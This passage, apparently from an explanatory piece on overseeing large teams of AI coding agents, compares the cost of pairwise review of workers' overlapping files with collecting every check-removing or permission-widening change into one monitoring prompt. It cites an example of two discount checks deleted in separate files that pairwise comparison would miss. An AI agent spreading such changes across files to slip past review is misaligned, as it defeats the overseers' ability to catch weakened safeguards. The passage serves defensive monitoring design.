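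A large team has to choose which pairs of workers to compare. If each of the 1,000 workers changes files that five others also use, there are 2,500 such pairs, and comparing them costs $600. This would not necessarily catch the two deleted discount checks, which were in different files. To catch those, the software could extract every change that removes a check or widens a permission and put them all into one prompt. At 200 tokens per worker, the prompt would have 200,000 tokens and cost $1.60. This would again be a flat context, with the same risk of the model overlooking something, but the model would be looking for one kind of problem instead of answering an unrelated question.
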